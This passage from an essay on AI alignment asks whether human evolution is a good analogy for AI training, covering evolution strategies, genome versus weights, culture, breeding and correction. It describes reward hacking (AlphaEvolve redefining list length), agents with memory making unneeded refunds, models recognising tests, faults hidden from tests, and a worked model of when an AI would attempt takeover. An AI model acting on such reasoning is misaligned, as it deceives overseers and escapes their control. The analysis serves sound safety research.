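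where σ sets the size of the noise. Suppose that a hack earns 10 points but survives in only one of 20 noisy copies, while an honest answer earns 6 and survives in 19 of them. If the other copies earn nothing, the hack averages 0.5 and the honest answer 5.7. A method that looks only at the exact weights would prefer the hack. Natural selection also tends to favour sturdy solutions when mutations are frequent, because the offspring of a fragile one often fail.

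Commenters on *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a blog post about the experiment, doubt that this will hold in general. As the noise shrinks, the evolution strategy estimates the same gradient as reinforcement learning. With larger noise it favors broad solutions, but nobody has shown that hacks are narrower than honest answers. If the hack in the example also survived in 19 of 20 copies, it would average 9.5 and win. One commenter proposes testing whether hacks are narrower by measuring how the reward changes around weights that produce one. The post also mentions a couple of hacked answers from the evolution strategy, while the paper reports none.

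Qiu and colleagues' evidence on hacking comes from one task and one model, with four runs for each setting. Follow-up papers examined other weaknesses. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) objects that the original study relied mostly on a single dataset and did not thoroughly analyse how continued training degrades a model. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports that, in two small models, evolution strategies caused significantly more forgetting of earlier abilities than GRPO did, apparently because they made larger changes to more of the weights. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead attributes the forgetting to overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training examples. Under suitable settings, the models it tested largely kept their other abilities.

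The same study found that models tuned by evolution strategies were more likely than GRPO models to solve a problem at least once in several attempts, and kept more variety in their answers. The difference resembles the 80/20 example, in which maximising expected reward eliminates the less rewarded action. The resemblance is loose, because an evolution strategy also improves an average reward, and it ends with one model rather than a lineage that has to survive bad years.

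Other forms of selection readily produce reward hacking. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves computer programs by having a language model mutate them and keeping the versions that score well. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that its users often encountered reward hacking. In one case the system created a new type of list and redefined what "length" meant for it. Having an AI critic check each experiment for known loopholes beforehand helped, but hacks remained common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds that excessive optimisation of a flawed score persists when developers don't change the model's weights and only pick the best-scoring of several answers.

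These results make it hard to rank the methods by safety. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares changing a model's weights, selecting among its answers and revising its prompts. Wahi shows that distance from the original model does not by itself determine which method is most vulnerable, and that changing where the scoring is flawed changes which behaviour each method favours. Staying close to the original model's behaviour is thus safer only if the flaw rewards behaviour that the original model rarely shows. This was true in the test of short answers, because the original model rarely replied with meaningless symbols. Staying close would protect less against a reward that favoured flattery, because many models already flatter their users.

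The hacking in this test was also not a case of divergence, since the symbols earned full marks, and the experiment did not examine what either model would pursue once circumstances changed. If hacks turn out to be fragile, gradient-based reinforcement learning will find more of them than mutation would, and developers will more often get behaviour they never wanted. The experiments so far give no reason to expect gradients to produce more or less divergence than mutation.

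## Does it matter that evolution passes on a genome and not a mind?

Qiu and colleagues tuned language models by mutating the weights themselves, so everything a model had learned went into the next round. Human parents pass on a genome, and their child has to learn nearly everything else again. In neuroscience, Midler and Vazquez (2026) likewise contrast genetic algorithms, which add noise to the weights of the networks that did best, with evolution, which they treat as improving the starting point from which a brain learns. The inheritance mark stands for this difference.

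### From genome to motivation

Natural selection changes which genomes are common. A genome builds a brain that can learn, along with circuits that make some experiences rewarding and others painful. Motivations form as the brain learns from these rewards over a lifetime. A child is born with circuits that make sweet food rewarding, for example, but starts to want ice cream only after eating some. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem that supplies its rewards.

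Gradient descent changes the network itself. If a network tends to flatter and flattery lowers its reward, training can weaken that tendency directly. Natural selection could weaken the tendency in people only through genes that affect how they learn to flatter.

The sizes differ enormously too. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, each of which is one of four letters and so holds 2 bits. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its neurons, so the genome has

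$$\frac{6\times 10^{9}\ \text{bits}}{10^{14}\ \text{synapses}} = 0.00006\ \text{bits per synapse}$$

or one bit for every 17,000 synapses. It can't specify them one by one and has to rely on general rules and on learning. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and training sets every one of them. At two bytes each they take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much as the genome.

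We can add the brain's built-in learning process and rewards to the selection diagram as a node, R, between the carrier and motivations. Quintin Pope argues that once we know these and a person's environment, evolutionary history tells us nothing more about what that person wants:

$$P(m \mid r, l, c) = P(m \mid r, l)$$

Here m is what the person wants, r is the learning process and rewards, l is what the person has lived through, and c is the criterion of natural selection. Evolution affects wants only through r, so wants can diverge from fitness either because the rewards don't match fitness or because the wants don't match the rewards.

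In the sucralose example, the mismatch is entirely between fitness and the brain's rewards. The person wants sweet things, as those rewards would lead us to expect. In AI training, the developers write the reward and apply it to the network themselves, so the closest human parallel is the link from rewards to wants, and in the sucralose example the wants matched the rewards. The link from fitness to rewards is more like the step from what developers intend to what they reward.

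### One correction per billion updates

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, at a conservative two per second, while natural selection makes one. In most animals, he argues, everything the brain learned is lost at death, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

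Pope uses this calculation to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. To repeat the process, AI developers would have to build an inner learner whose rewards leave out what the developers want, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He considers this a terrible idea even for someone who cares only about capabilities.

The calculation also matters for motivations. If a young man starts to care more about chess than about having children, natural selection can only make genomes like his slightly rarer in the next generation, whereas gradient descent can correct a network after every batch. A brain update and a generation of selection are not really comparable, but even if Pope's figure were a thousand times too high, there would still be more than a million brain updates per generation.

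Pope also objects to the idea that humans were trained in the ancestral environment and deployed in the modern one. Nobody alive today grew up in the ancestral environment, and people learn throughout their lives, so he regards ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs. On this view, they are like two networks trained from scratch on different data, and it would be no surprise if those networks ended up with different goals. In CoinRun, by contrast, a single trained agent played new levels.

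I think Pope's account is right about minds but not about the circuits that reward them. Those circuits evolved in one environment and now operate, little changed, in another. Some people have also seen their environment change within one lifetime. Many of those who took the contraceptive pill in the 1960s had grown up without it and still saw its appeal. Their brains were still learning, so they weren't exactly like a network with fixed weights, but their case is much closer to training followed by deployment than Pope's account suggests.

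### Kulveit on culture

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputes Pope's account of evolutionary history. Animals pass on information in many ways besides genes, including imitation, hormones, symbiotic microbes and changes to the environment such as beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of neurons respond both when the monkey performs a hand action and when it sees another perform it, which suggests a large capacity for learning by imitation. If passing on more of what a brain had learned was so valuable, and the means already existed, it is odd that the benefit went unused for so long.

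Kulveit suggests that culture was a new kind of search. Once ideas spread from brain to brain faster than people forgot them, the ideas themselves began to evolve. This search ran on many brains at once and continued after any one person died. Through it, people found fire, symbolic language and specialised trade. In his toy example, any ancestor who repeats a certain string of 128 bits gains a 50 per cent advantage in fitness. Ancestors could have had ample capacity to pass on such a string long before anyone found it. Its discovery would then bring sudden progress, and comparing rates of learning would not predict when that would happen.

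One could reply that the older channels are far weaker than speech. A young beaver benefits from its parents' dam but doesn't learn an improved design from it, and imitation teaches how to do something but not why it works. So Pope could say that other animals pass on some learning but cannot keep improving it over generations. Kulveit's more lasting point is that nobody knows which change came first. For about ten thousand generations, genes evolved in conditions that culture had already altered, so an unusual human trait today may be a result of culture rather than its cause.

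Kulveit also says that evolution kept brains mostly aligned with fitness in every species except ours. Other animals also have genomes that build learning brains, so having two levels can't be enough to produce a large divergence. Human-made surroundings do mislead other animals, as when newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards street lights instead of the sea. Unlike turtles, people used culture to create the options that drew them away from fitness.

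People also get some of their wants from culture. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares credit Christian universalism with a role in ending most slavery. They suggest that the belief may have spread partly because it moved Christians to send missionaries. Neither genes nor an individual's rewards would have been enough to predict that.

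### Could evolution have made people want fitness?

Pope also argues that evolution never had a chance to make humans want inclusive genetic fitness, because no early human had the concept. On one theory of how values form, a reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. A simple version of this theory is:

$$\Delta w_j = \eta\, r\, a_j$$

Let w be the strength of a person's desire for something, j. A reward changes w by η × r × a, where η is the learning rate, r is the reward, and a is how active the idea of j was just before the reward. A child who eats a fig while thinking about it comes to want figs. The idea of inclusive genetic fitness wasn't active in anyone, so a was zero and no reward could create a desire for it. Selection had no variation to work on either, because nobody had even the beginnings of such a desire.

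Hubinger and colleagues make a related point about the genome's size. Early humans could see food and feel pain, so a few genes were enough to attach rewards to these. But nothing they saw could have taught them about DNA, so to make them want to spread it, the genome would have had to encode a model of DNA and of how everyday actions affect its spread.

As Cannell's Sumerian showed, people long ago had ideas close to fitness, such as a thriving family line. Pope can reply that people want these things much more often than they want fitness, as his theory predicts. But feedback on such goals comes very late. A woman may not know until old age whether she will have many grandchildren, and by then her brain can learn little from the result, while sweetness rewards her within seconds.

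By contrast, before anyone rewards a language model for good answers, it has usually been trained on a great deal of text about honesty, helpfulness and what AI developers hope to build. The idea of the user's good can therefore already be active when the model is rewarded, and the reward can strengthen it.

The same reading also supplies the ideas behind many proxies. Along with the concept of what developers want, which makes the intended motivation possible, the model learns a concept of what raters like, which makes flattery possible. Suppose that when a model writes a helpful reply, the idea of the user's good has an activity of 0.3 and the idea of the user's approval has an activity of 0.9. By the simple rule, every reward then strengthens the desire for approval three times as much as the desire for the user's good.

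Having a concept is also different from being motivated by it. A con artist can understand trust very well without valuing it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that one can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and likewise predict friendly people without becoming friendly. They compare a language model to someone shut in a box who learns from trillions of examples to predict the conversation of very alien creatures.

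Modern biologists understand fitness and mostly don't pursue it, but they learned the concept after many of their wants had formed, and nothing has rewarded them for acting on it since. A language model has concepts before the rewards begin, so its developers can try to reinforce one it already has. Natural selection never had that opportunity, which makes our indifference to fitness less informative about AI. Whether the developers will succeed depends on which of the model's many concepts their rewards strengthen.

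### How a small genome could favour real friends

Yudkowsky and Soares draw nearly the opposite lesson from the size of the genome. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that our ancestors gained a great deal from looking friendly, but the genome had no room for a complete guide to faking it. Genes that produced real friends were a simple way to make people who looked like good friends. Our ancestors also had to look honest before they were clever enough to tell when a lie was safe, so some of them ended up actually caring about honesty.

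Natural selection could add only a few bits of information to the genome per generation. At five bits per generation, ten thousand generations would add 50,000 bits, or about 6 kilobytes. Gradient descent takes in far more information from each batch, so it can store a vast number of separate conversational patterns. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that it still has some bias towards simple solutions, but they think this bias is much weaker than natural selection's.

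This could change the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that real friendliness takes 1,000 bits to specify and earns 95 per cent of the possible reward, while a guide to being friendly only when it pays takes 100,000 bits and earns all of it. A process limited to 50,000 bits can specify only real friendliness, but a large network has room for either, and the guide scores better.

They tell a similar story about empathy. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and because their brains were much alike, each could use his own as a template to guess what others felt. This simulation also affected his own feelings, which may be why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on his toe. A network does not begin with a human body or a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself.

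In this account, real friendliness is itself a divergence from what selection favoured. Selection rewarded people for seeming friendly when that helped them reproduce, but it produced people who care about their friends even when it doesn't help. A network with room for the full guide would match its criterion more closely than humans match theirs, and we would like it less. The argument therefore gives a reason to fear AI systems that do exactly what their reward favours, as distinct from systems that come to want something else.

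The outcome also depends on the reward. If developers could detect faked friendliness well enough that it earned no extra reward, the longer guide to deception would have no advantage. It may also be easier for a network trained on text about millions of friendly people to act like one of them than to assemble such a guide. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that acting like a friend is different from being one, but this doesn't tell us whether training will strengthen the friendship or the act.

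Gradient descent's direct access to motivations may help developers instil a concept that evolution could not, but it may also let a network learn pretence where humans learned the real thing. The net effect could go either way. For the selection diagram, this means the human case doesn't set an upper limit on how often AI systems turn out badly, as it would if direct access could only help.

### Is a lifetime the better comparison?

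In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes proposes a different match, in which the genome corresponds to the program code that developers write. The two comparisons line up as follows:

| In humans | AI counterpart if training is like evolution | AI counterpart if training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | The engineers |
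| Genome | Weights | Code for training and running the system |
| A lifetime's learning | Learning in context or from stored memory | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the system acts in use | How the trained system acts |

Byrnes argued that nobody has good reason to repeat evolution's search for a learning algorithm from scratch. Automated search suits programs that run quickly and are too complicated to write by hand, such as an image classifier that has to capture every shape and colour of truck. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on large computers, and they rest on a few simple principles that people can write down. He granted that GPT-3, an early large language model, could be said to have acquired a kind of learning algorithm through training, but he did not think that kind was sufficient for general intelligence.

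Pope gives further reasons to prefer this comparison. Brains and large networks both have huge numbers of adjustable connections. Researchers can also study billions of living people with different rewards and upbringings, whereas human evolution left few records of what it favoured. In predicting how an AI's values relate to its training, Pope once gave about 60 per cent of the weight to learning within a lifetime and about 4 per cent to evolution. He later shifted a good deal of weight towards results from machine learning itself.

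The lifetime comparison still predicts divergence. Most people would refuse to press a button that stimulated their brain's reward circuits as much as possible but killed someone in their family. They came to want particular people and things that had been rewarding, and they still want them when more reward is available elsewhere. What they want has therefore diverged from the brain's reward, though in a fairly predictable way. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a future without them, and Pope doubts that giving that person great power would change this.

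The prediction is less reassuring when the rewards are unfamiliar. People who love dogs have human reward circuits, and a snake with human intelligence would probably learn different values from the same childhood, as Pope accepts. AI systems have neither human nor snake reward circuits, only the rewards that developers choose, so the lifetime comparison also needs a difference mark at the rewards.

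Byrnes still expects the developers of future AI systems to get unpleasant surprises if those systems can invent new technology and act without close supervision. He illustrates this with an imaginary engineer who designed the human brain on the savannah 100,000 years ago in order to spread genes. She makes injury painful and sugar pleasant, adds an urge to explore, tests the design and leaves it to run. Today she would find people exploring video games from their sofas and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Byrnes reaches much the same conclusion as the evolution argument without relying on natural selection.

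### Reasoning, memory and a second level

Some writers accept two levels in AI as well. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares training to evolution and the start of each session of use to a birth. *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* (van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, 2026) similarly describes training as very fast evolution. On this view, learning within a conversation corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and it is lost in much the same way. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this loss to amnesia.

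Buckman mentions two difficulties with his comparison. Language models already have more parameters than human DNA has letters, and a model at the start of a session is far more advanced than a newborn. The second difficulty seems more serious to me, because a newborn has to form nearly all her motivations, while a model begins each conversation with whatever motivations its weights contain.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, come closer to Pope's figure for a brain. If developers update the weights once after 1,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each, the model takes 100 million steps of thought per update, about a twelfth of Pope's figure. But gradient descent can adjust the weights based on the whole chain of thought, and the next attempt starts from the adjusted weights. Evolution cannot adjust a genome based on what an animal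 thought, and every newborn starts learning from scratch.

Stored memory lets a system keep what it learns during use. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes models that write notes for later sessions, or summarise a long conversation so they can continue it. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats continual learning, or learning during use, as managing what is in the model's context.

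Byrnes doubts that this can replace changes to the weights. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines giving linear algebra textbooks, in context, to a language model whose training data contain nothing about the subject. Every time the model produces a token, it has to make sense of the books again within a limited number of layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which depends on earlier ideas, so he expects the model to fail however many notes it writes. A human student would succeed because her brain changes as she studies.

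Byrnes's opponents reply that the model could write explanations suited to itself. Once it had worked out a good account of a matrix, later steps could read it and build on it. Byrnes answers that this only makes the textbook longer. Nobody had run the experiment when he proposed it. People in the industry also disagree about how soon continual learning will work well. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saw the lack of it as a major obstacle, while Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

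A system's conduct can change during use even if Byrnes is right. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested language models with and without a memory of past successes and failures. None of the models gave unsafe responses in that test without the memory, but some did with it, and some began to hack rewards during use. For instance, a customer service agent might note that refunds earned high ratings and start to offer refunds that nobody needed. *SEABench* (2026) describes how an agent can keep a change that helped with one task, apply it too widely, and reveal access details in a later task that an unchanged copy does not reveal.

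Ratings during use can restore part of the human arrangement by acting as a second criterion, separate from the one in training. The agent adapts to them while its weights stay the same. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) found that models that started out aligned drifted towards whatever behaviour had been rewarded. But these results concern behaviour, and an agent that follows a bad note may have no new motivation. Deleting the note might restore its old conduct, whereas destroying a person's diary would not remove her habits. Updating the weights during use would be more like human learning, because the agent would then carry the change into every context.

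Memory that many agents share is a counterpart to human culture. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists the spread of goals and values between copies of a model as one way that motivations could change after deployment, along with an agent's reflection on its own goals and learning from experiences that developers did not select. If agents find another agent's note persuasive and copy it, the note can spread without making any of them more useful or earning them more reward. Kulveit's second search would then have begun among AI systems, and neither the genome nor a single lifetime is a good model of where it would lead.

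## Does it matter that developers can watch and correct?

When agents copy one another's notes, developers can read the notes, delete the bad ones and retrain the agents, but nobody did this for early humans. Natural selection works without foresight, so humans could not adapt to sucralose before it existed, and there was no intended result to check them against. The feedback mark in the diagram represents this difference.

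### MacAskill's list

In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill accepts evolution as a way to give a layperson the gist of AI training, but thinks it a bad guide to how hard alignment is. Evolution was not trying to produce creatures that would still maximise fitness in new circumstances, he argues, whereas developers are trying to do the equivalent. He adds that developers can:

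- watch a system in a wide range of environments, including some chosen to bring out bad behaviour;
- shape an individual mind in detail throughout training, where evolution had to pick among randomly varied genomes;
- use interpretability tools, which partly reveal what is happening inside a network;
- train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution strongly rewards.

These abilities belong in different parts of the selection diagram. The pressure and inheritance marks cover the detailed shaping of a mind. Testing gives developers a reason to change the next criterion, for example by training against power-seeking. Interpretability adds an arrow that evolution lacked, from motivations directly to the next criterion, because developers who can see a wrong motivation can change the criterion before that motivation causes wrong behaviour.

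*Training on probes research ideas* considers what might have happened if evolution could have modified human instincts as quickly as the world changed. It could have adjusted the circuits that respond to candy, pornography and gossip magazines, and people's instincts would then have served fitness in a wider range of circumstances.

Defenders of the book object that MacAskill's list describes the whole process of developing an AI system, including the people who examine results and step in. On their reading, chapter 4 uses evolution only to show how hard it is to predict the result of a single training run. The diagram partly supports them, since feedback from one round cannot change the motivations already formed in it.

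But developers can also pause a run, inspect the half-trained network and change the data. The book does not clearly separate single runs from the larger process either. If its argument covered only gradient descent on a fixed set of examples, it would need a further step to apply to AI as companies build it. The book's defenders find that step in its other premises, that wrong motivations are hard to spot and hard to patch. On either reading of chapter 4, whether MacAskill's list answers the argument therefore depends on how well developers can spot and patch wrong motivations.

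### Breeding as an experiment on the criterion

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because people deliberately shape AI training. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) would quite likely show both traits across the present range of human behaviour. He also thinks the breeding programme might not break down until human abilities were far beyond today's, if the smartest of the friendly humans kept running it carefully.

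Breeding is a useful comparison because it changes only part of the diagram. A breeder replaces natural selection's criterion with her own and can revise it each generation, but she still works through genomes that build brains. If breeding produces friendly animals, it does so despite the differences that the pressure and inheritance marks represent.

Dogs are an encouraging case. They have smaller adrenal glands than wolves, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of the exceptions are breeds that people selected for aggression. Breeders never selected dogs for pursuing inclusive genetic fitness, so the fact that dogs don't pursue it isn't a failure of breeding.

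The closest thing to a controlled experiment began in Siberia in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness. Each year his team tested how the young foxes reacted to people and bred only the tamest, usually less than 5 per cent of the males and about a fifth of the females. The tamest class of foxes whimpered for attention and licked their handlers. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment, reported in 1999 that this class made up 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent by the time she wrote, after 30 to 35 generations.

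Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that Belyaev's foxes descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where people had already bred foxes for decades and where some were friendly or had spotted coats. This mainly undermines the popular claim that selection for tameness alone gave the foxes spots and floppy ears; the rise in tameness itself is not in dispute. The foxes' ancestry also means that Belyaev started with useful variation, which would help explain the speed of the result.

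Breeding foxes and dogs has shown that selection can produce a chosen disposition in the conditions where breeders test for it, but not what that disposition would lead to if the animal gained new options. A superintelligent dog that loved its owner might decide that humans are poor owners and build a world full of better ones who never go to work. Breeders could select against that preference only if it affected something they could observe in ordinary dogs.

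Selection can also change traits that nobody is checking. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection for hiding from prey didn't stop tigers from becoming conspicuous to humans. Breeding pugs for flat faces also gave them breathing problems. Such surprises could be worse in AI, because every breed of dog has a body and brain that people have known for thousands of years, while neural networks have no such familiar starting point.

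One reply, from research on how networks generalise, is that gradient descent tends to find simple functions that fit the training data, rather than picking at random from all the strange networks that would pass the same tests. Developers can also specify what they want with billions of examples, which dog breeders cannot do. But the simplest function that fits the data may still be the wrong one. In the maze with red doors, "reach something red" is at least as simple as "reach a door".

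### What domestication leaves open

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has made a different evolutionary argument. He argued that competition between AI systems meets the conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success) and will therefore tend to make the systems selfish. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets these conditions and has often produced meek and obedient animals. They think the outcome depends on who does the selecting. By the usual biological test, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 through competition in the wild.

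They warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army could select AI systems for how well they kill, and those systems would be fully domesticated.

Boudry and Friederich also consider the objection that an AI system could understand how people select among systems and hide its selfishness. They find this close to circular, because the system must already be selfish to want to hide it. For natural selection to be the cause, the selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This reply succeeds against Hendrycks, but the argument from human evolution doesn't require selfishness to build up over generations. A single training run could produce an unwanted motivation as a proxy, and that motivation could then give the system a reason to pass later tests. Boudry and Friederich set such possibilities aside because they don't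 count as Darwinian.

### Correction is also selection

Developers cannot respond to everything a system might do, only to what they observe. The feedback arrow therefore starts from behaviour in tests:

$$B^{\text{test}}_t = f_B(M_t, N^{\text{test}}_t, U_B), \qquad C_{t+1} = f_C(C_t, B^{\text{test}}_t, U_C)$$

N with the superscript is the set of situations in the tests, and the other symbols are as before. If two motivations lead to the same behaviour in all of those situations, they lead to the same criterion in the next round, so retraining does not favour the right one. Only interpretability could distinguish them, because it has a direct arrow from motivations.

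Suppose that a system has 100 faults, of which tests can reveal 90, and that each round of correction removes half of the faults that tests can still reveal. After n rounds, the share of remaining faults that are hidden is:

$$\frac{10}{10 + 90\times 0.5^{\,n}}$$

The share of faults that tests miss rises from 10 per cent to 78 per cent after five rounds of correction. Correction has done a great deal of good by then, since only about 13 faults remain, but developers can learn much less about those faults from a clean test result. Correction may also change a fault so that tests miss it. If this happens to one in ten of the faults that seem to disappear, the system will have about 19 hidden faults after five rounds instead of 10.

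Rob Bensinger of MIRI, which Soares leads, expects this sort of result. In *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he agrees that developers have many tools evolution lacked, but argues that the easy fixes look convincing and fail under pressure. He says training produces a mix of drives whose balance happens to produce good performance, and a patch shifts that balance without removing the drives. He gives the example of a model that researchers carefully teach to behave, but that misbehaves when users switch to Portuguese.

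A failure like that is easy to repair once someone finds it, for example by adding Portuguese to the training. But the repair is little evidence of how the model will behave in the next language unless it has made the model's good behaviour more general. Repairs can have this effect, as in CoinRun, where adding a few levels with randomly placed coins made the agent pursue the coin far more reliably. Whether a correction fixes the root cause or only a symptom is therefore an empirical question, and the answer can differ between faults.

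### A simulated population under test

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studies correction as selection in a computer model. Each simulated AI holds a set of beliefs. Every belief b has a true value v(b), which is how much good or harm it does, and an alignment signal a(b), which is how good it looks in a test. Beliefs that do harm but look good count as deceptive. A test question q activates belief b to a degree A(b,q), and an AI's score on the question is the average signal of the activated beliefs:

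$$F_q = \sum_b \frac{A(b,q)}{\sum_{b'} A(b',q)}\,a(b)$$

An AI's chance of leaving copies in the next generation is proportional to e^(βF), where F is its average score and β is the strength of selection. If one AI scores 0.1 more than another, it is about 1.1 times as likely to be copied when β is 1 and about 4.5 times as likely when β is 15. The true value of an AI's beliefs has no direct effect on this chance.

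The quality of the test is the correlation ρ between signal and true value. In the simplest version of the model, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is:

$$R = \frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

This gives 25 per cent when the signal carries no information about true value, about 10 per cent when ρ is 0.8, and zero when ρ is 1. With an uninformative signal, selection then raised the deceptive share to about 35 per cent, because it removed beliefs that looked bad and kept harmful ones that looked good. Improving the test by raising ρ from 0 to 1 increased the average true value at the end from about −0.03 to 0.40. Selecting more strongly on the same test hardly changed it.

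Eicher then replaced the single distribution of beliefs with three clusters, one of them deceptive. When that cluster supplied 10 per cent of the beliefs, 32 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive, a result he calls troubling. These figures are not directly comparable, because some beliefs from the neutral cluster were also harmful but looked good. Randomly replacing beliefs, the model's form of mutation, raised the average test score under strong selection from about 0.70 to 0.96. Under mutation, true value was slightly lower when selection was stronger, so the higher scores brought no real benefit.

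In the last set of simulations, Eicher let the evaluators respond. Adapting the tests to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.060 when nothing else changed. Evaluators whose ρ gradually improved cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell by 0.101, and the gain in true value was too small to distinguish clearly from chance. Only the combination of improving evaluators, changing tests and mutation clearly improved both true value, which rose by 0.122, and the deceptive share, which fell by 8.7 points.

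Test scores under this combination changed by −0.006, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the paper's conclusion claims that they improved too. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. He suggests that mutation supplies new beliefs for the better tests to select. Without it, a population may settle on its early beliefs before the evaluators have improved.

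The simulation assumes that evaluators get better, which critics of current methods doubt. The program improves them by raising ρ, and nothing in the model represents how hard it is to tell what an AI system wants. The simulated AIs' beliefs also don't change in response to the tests, so none of them hides anything on purpose. Within these limits, the result supports the modest claim that more pressure on a fixed test is a poor substitute for a better test.

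### How well testing works now

Developers can test a system before release and hold it back if they find a serious fault, whereas natural selection cannot hold back a finished organism because of what it might do later. But developers who find a fault may not know how to remove it.

Developers' results differ widely in Gray Swan's reward hacking scenarios, which is some evidence that correction can work. Flattery has been harder to correct, perhaps because users like it and companies want users to enjoy their products. If so, the developers' own criterion is at fault, and better feedback about users' enjoyment would make the problem worse.

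Tests are less informative if a model can recognise them. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Later models have probably improved at this. A model that can recognise a test could behave differently in one, though the ability alone doesn't show that it does.

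Partial recognition need not ruin a large set of tests. Suppose that a model misbehaves a tenth of the time when it believes a situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of n tests, the chance that it passes all of them is:

$$P(\text{no failure}) = 0.9^{\,n(1-r)}$$

With 1,000 tests, a model that recognises 90 per cent of them as tests has about one chance in 40,000 of passing them all. The chance rises to 35 per cent if it recognises 99 per cent, and to 90 per cent if it recognises 99.9 per cent. This assumes that all the tests are equally easy to recognise, but a test that offers a model a dramatic opportunity is probably the easiest, because such opportunities seldom arise in ordinary use.

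### Options that no test can offer

Contraception gave people an option their ancestors never had. A very capable AI system could have a far bigger one, the chance to take control from the people who oversee it. Asking a person to imagine being emperor of the galaxy wouldn't show how he would behave as emperor, and it would be reckless to make him emperor to find out. Developers would have the same problem testing what an AI would do with the chance to take control.

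Bensinger compares the problem to a ruler who thinks his general can never stage a coup because he gives the general only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, tests run while the general is too weak to succeed don't reliably show what he will do once he is strong enough. If the ruler could read the general's mind and found him wondering whether a coup would work yet, he might train the thought away, but the training would still have to hold once a coup could succeed.

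Gradual progress could lead to a sudden change in an AI system's behaviour. Suppose the system values taking control at 100, cooperating at 20 and a failed attempt to take control at 0. If it cares only about the average result, it will make an attempt when its chance of success is above 20 per cent. It will therefore cooperate in every test where that chance is 1, 5 or 10 per cent.

MacAskill suggests that a misaligned AI could be safe to live with if it were risk-averse. If the system in the example values each outcome by its square root, cooperation is worth 4.5 and control is worth 10, so the threshold rises to 45 per cent. Agreements that gave the system more in return for cooperating would raise it further. Bensinger objects that cooperation can be risky too, because people might replace a cooperative system or build a rival. If cooperation brings its reward only half the time, the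 threshold in the example falls to 22 per cent.

Developers can also try to fool a system with a false chance to take over, but this works only while they can make one that the system can't recognize as false. The threshold in the example, however, is exact only because the system knows its own chances. Real systems make mistakes, as the agents in the ExploitGym test did about the scorer. If many systems misjudged their chances, some would try too early, and developers might get a warning from their failed attempts. Such warnings become less likely as systems get better at judging when they would succeed, and they help only if developers respond by removing the motivation and not just the clumsy attempts.

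MacAskill relies on a gradual approach for a different reason. He wants people to align or control a system slightly below human level, then use its help with the next one, and so on in small steps. Each system would be similar enough to the last for the previous tests to remain useful. The example of the general is a good objection to the claim that small steps are enough by themselves, but a weaker one if those steps also bring better tools for looking inside the systems, since the tools could reveal a motivation before a system has the option to act on it.

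### Motivations that change later

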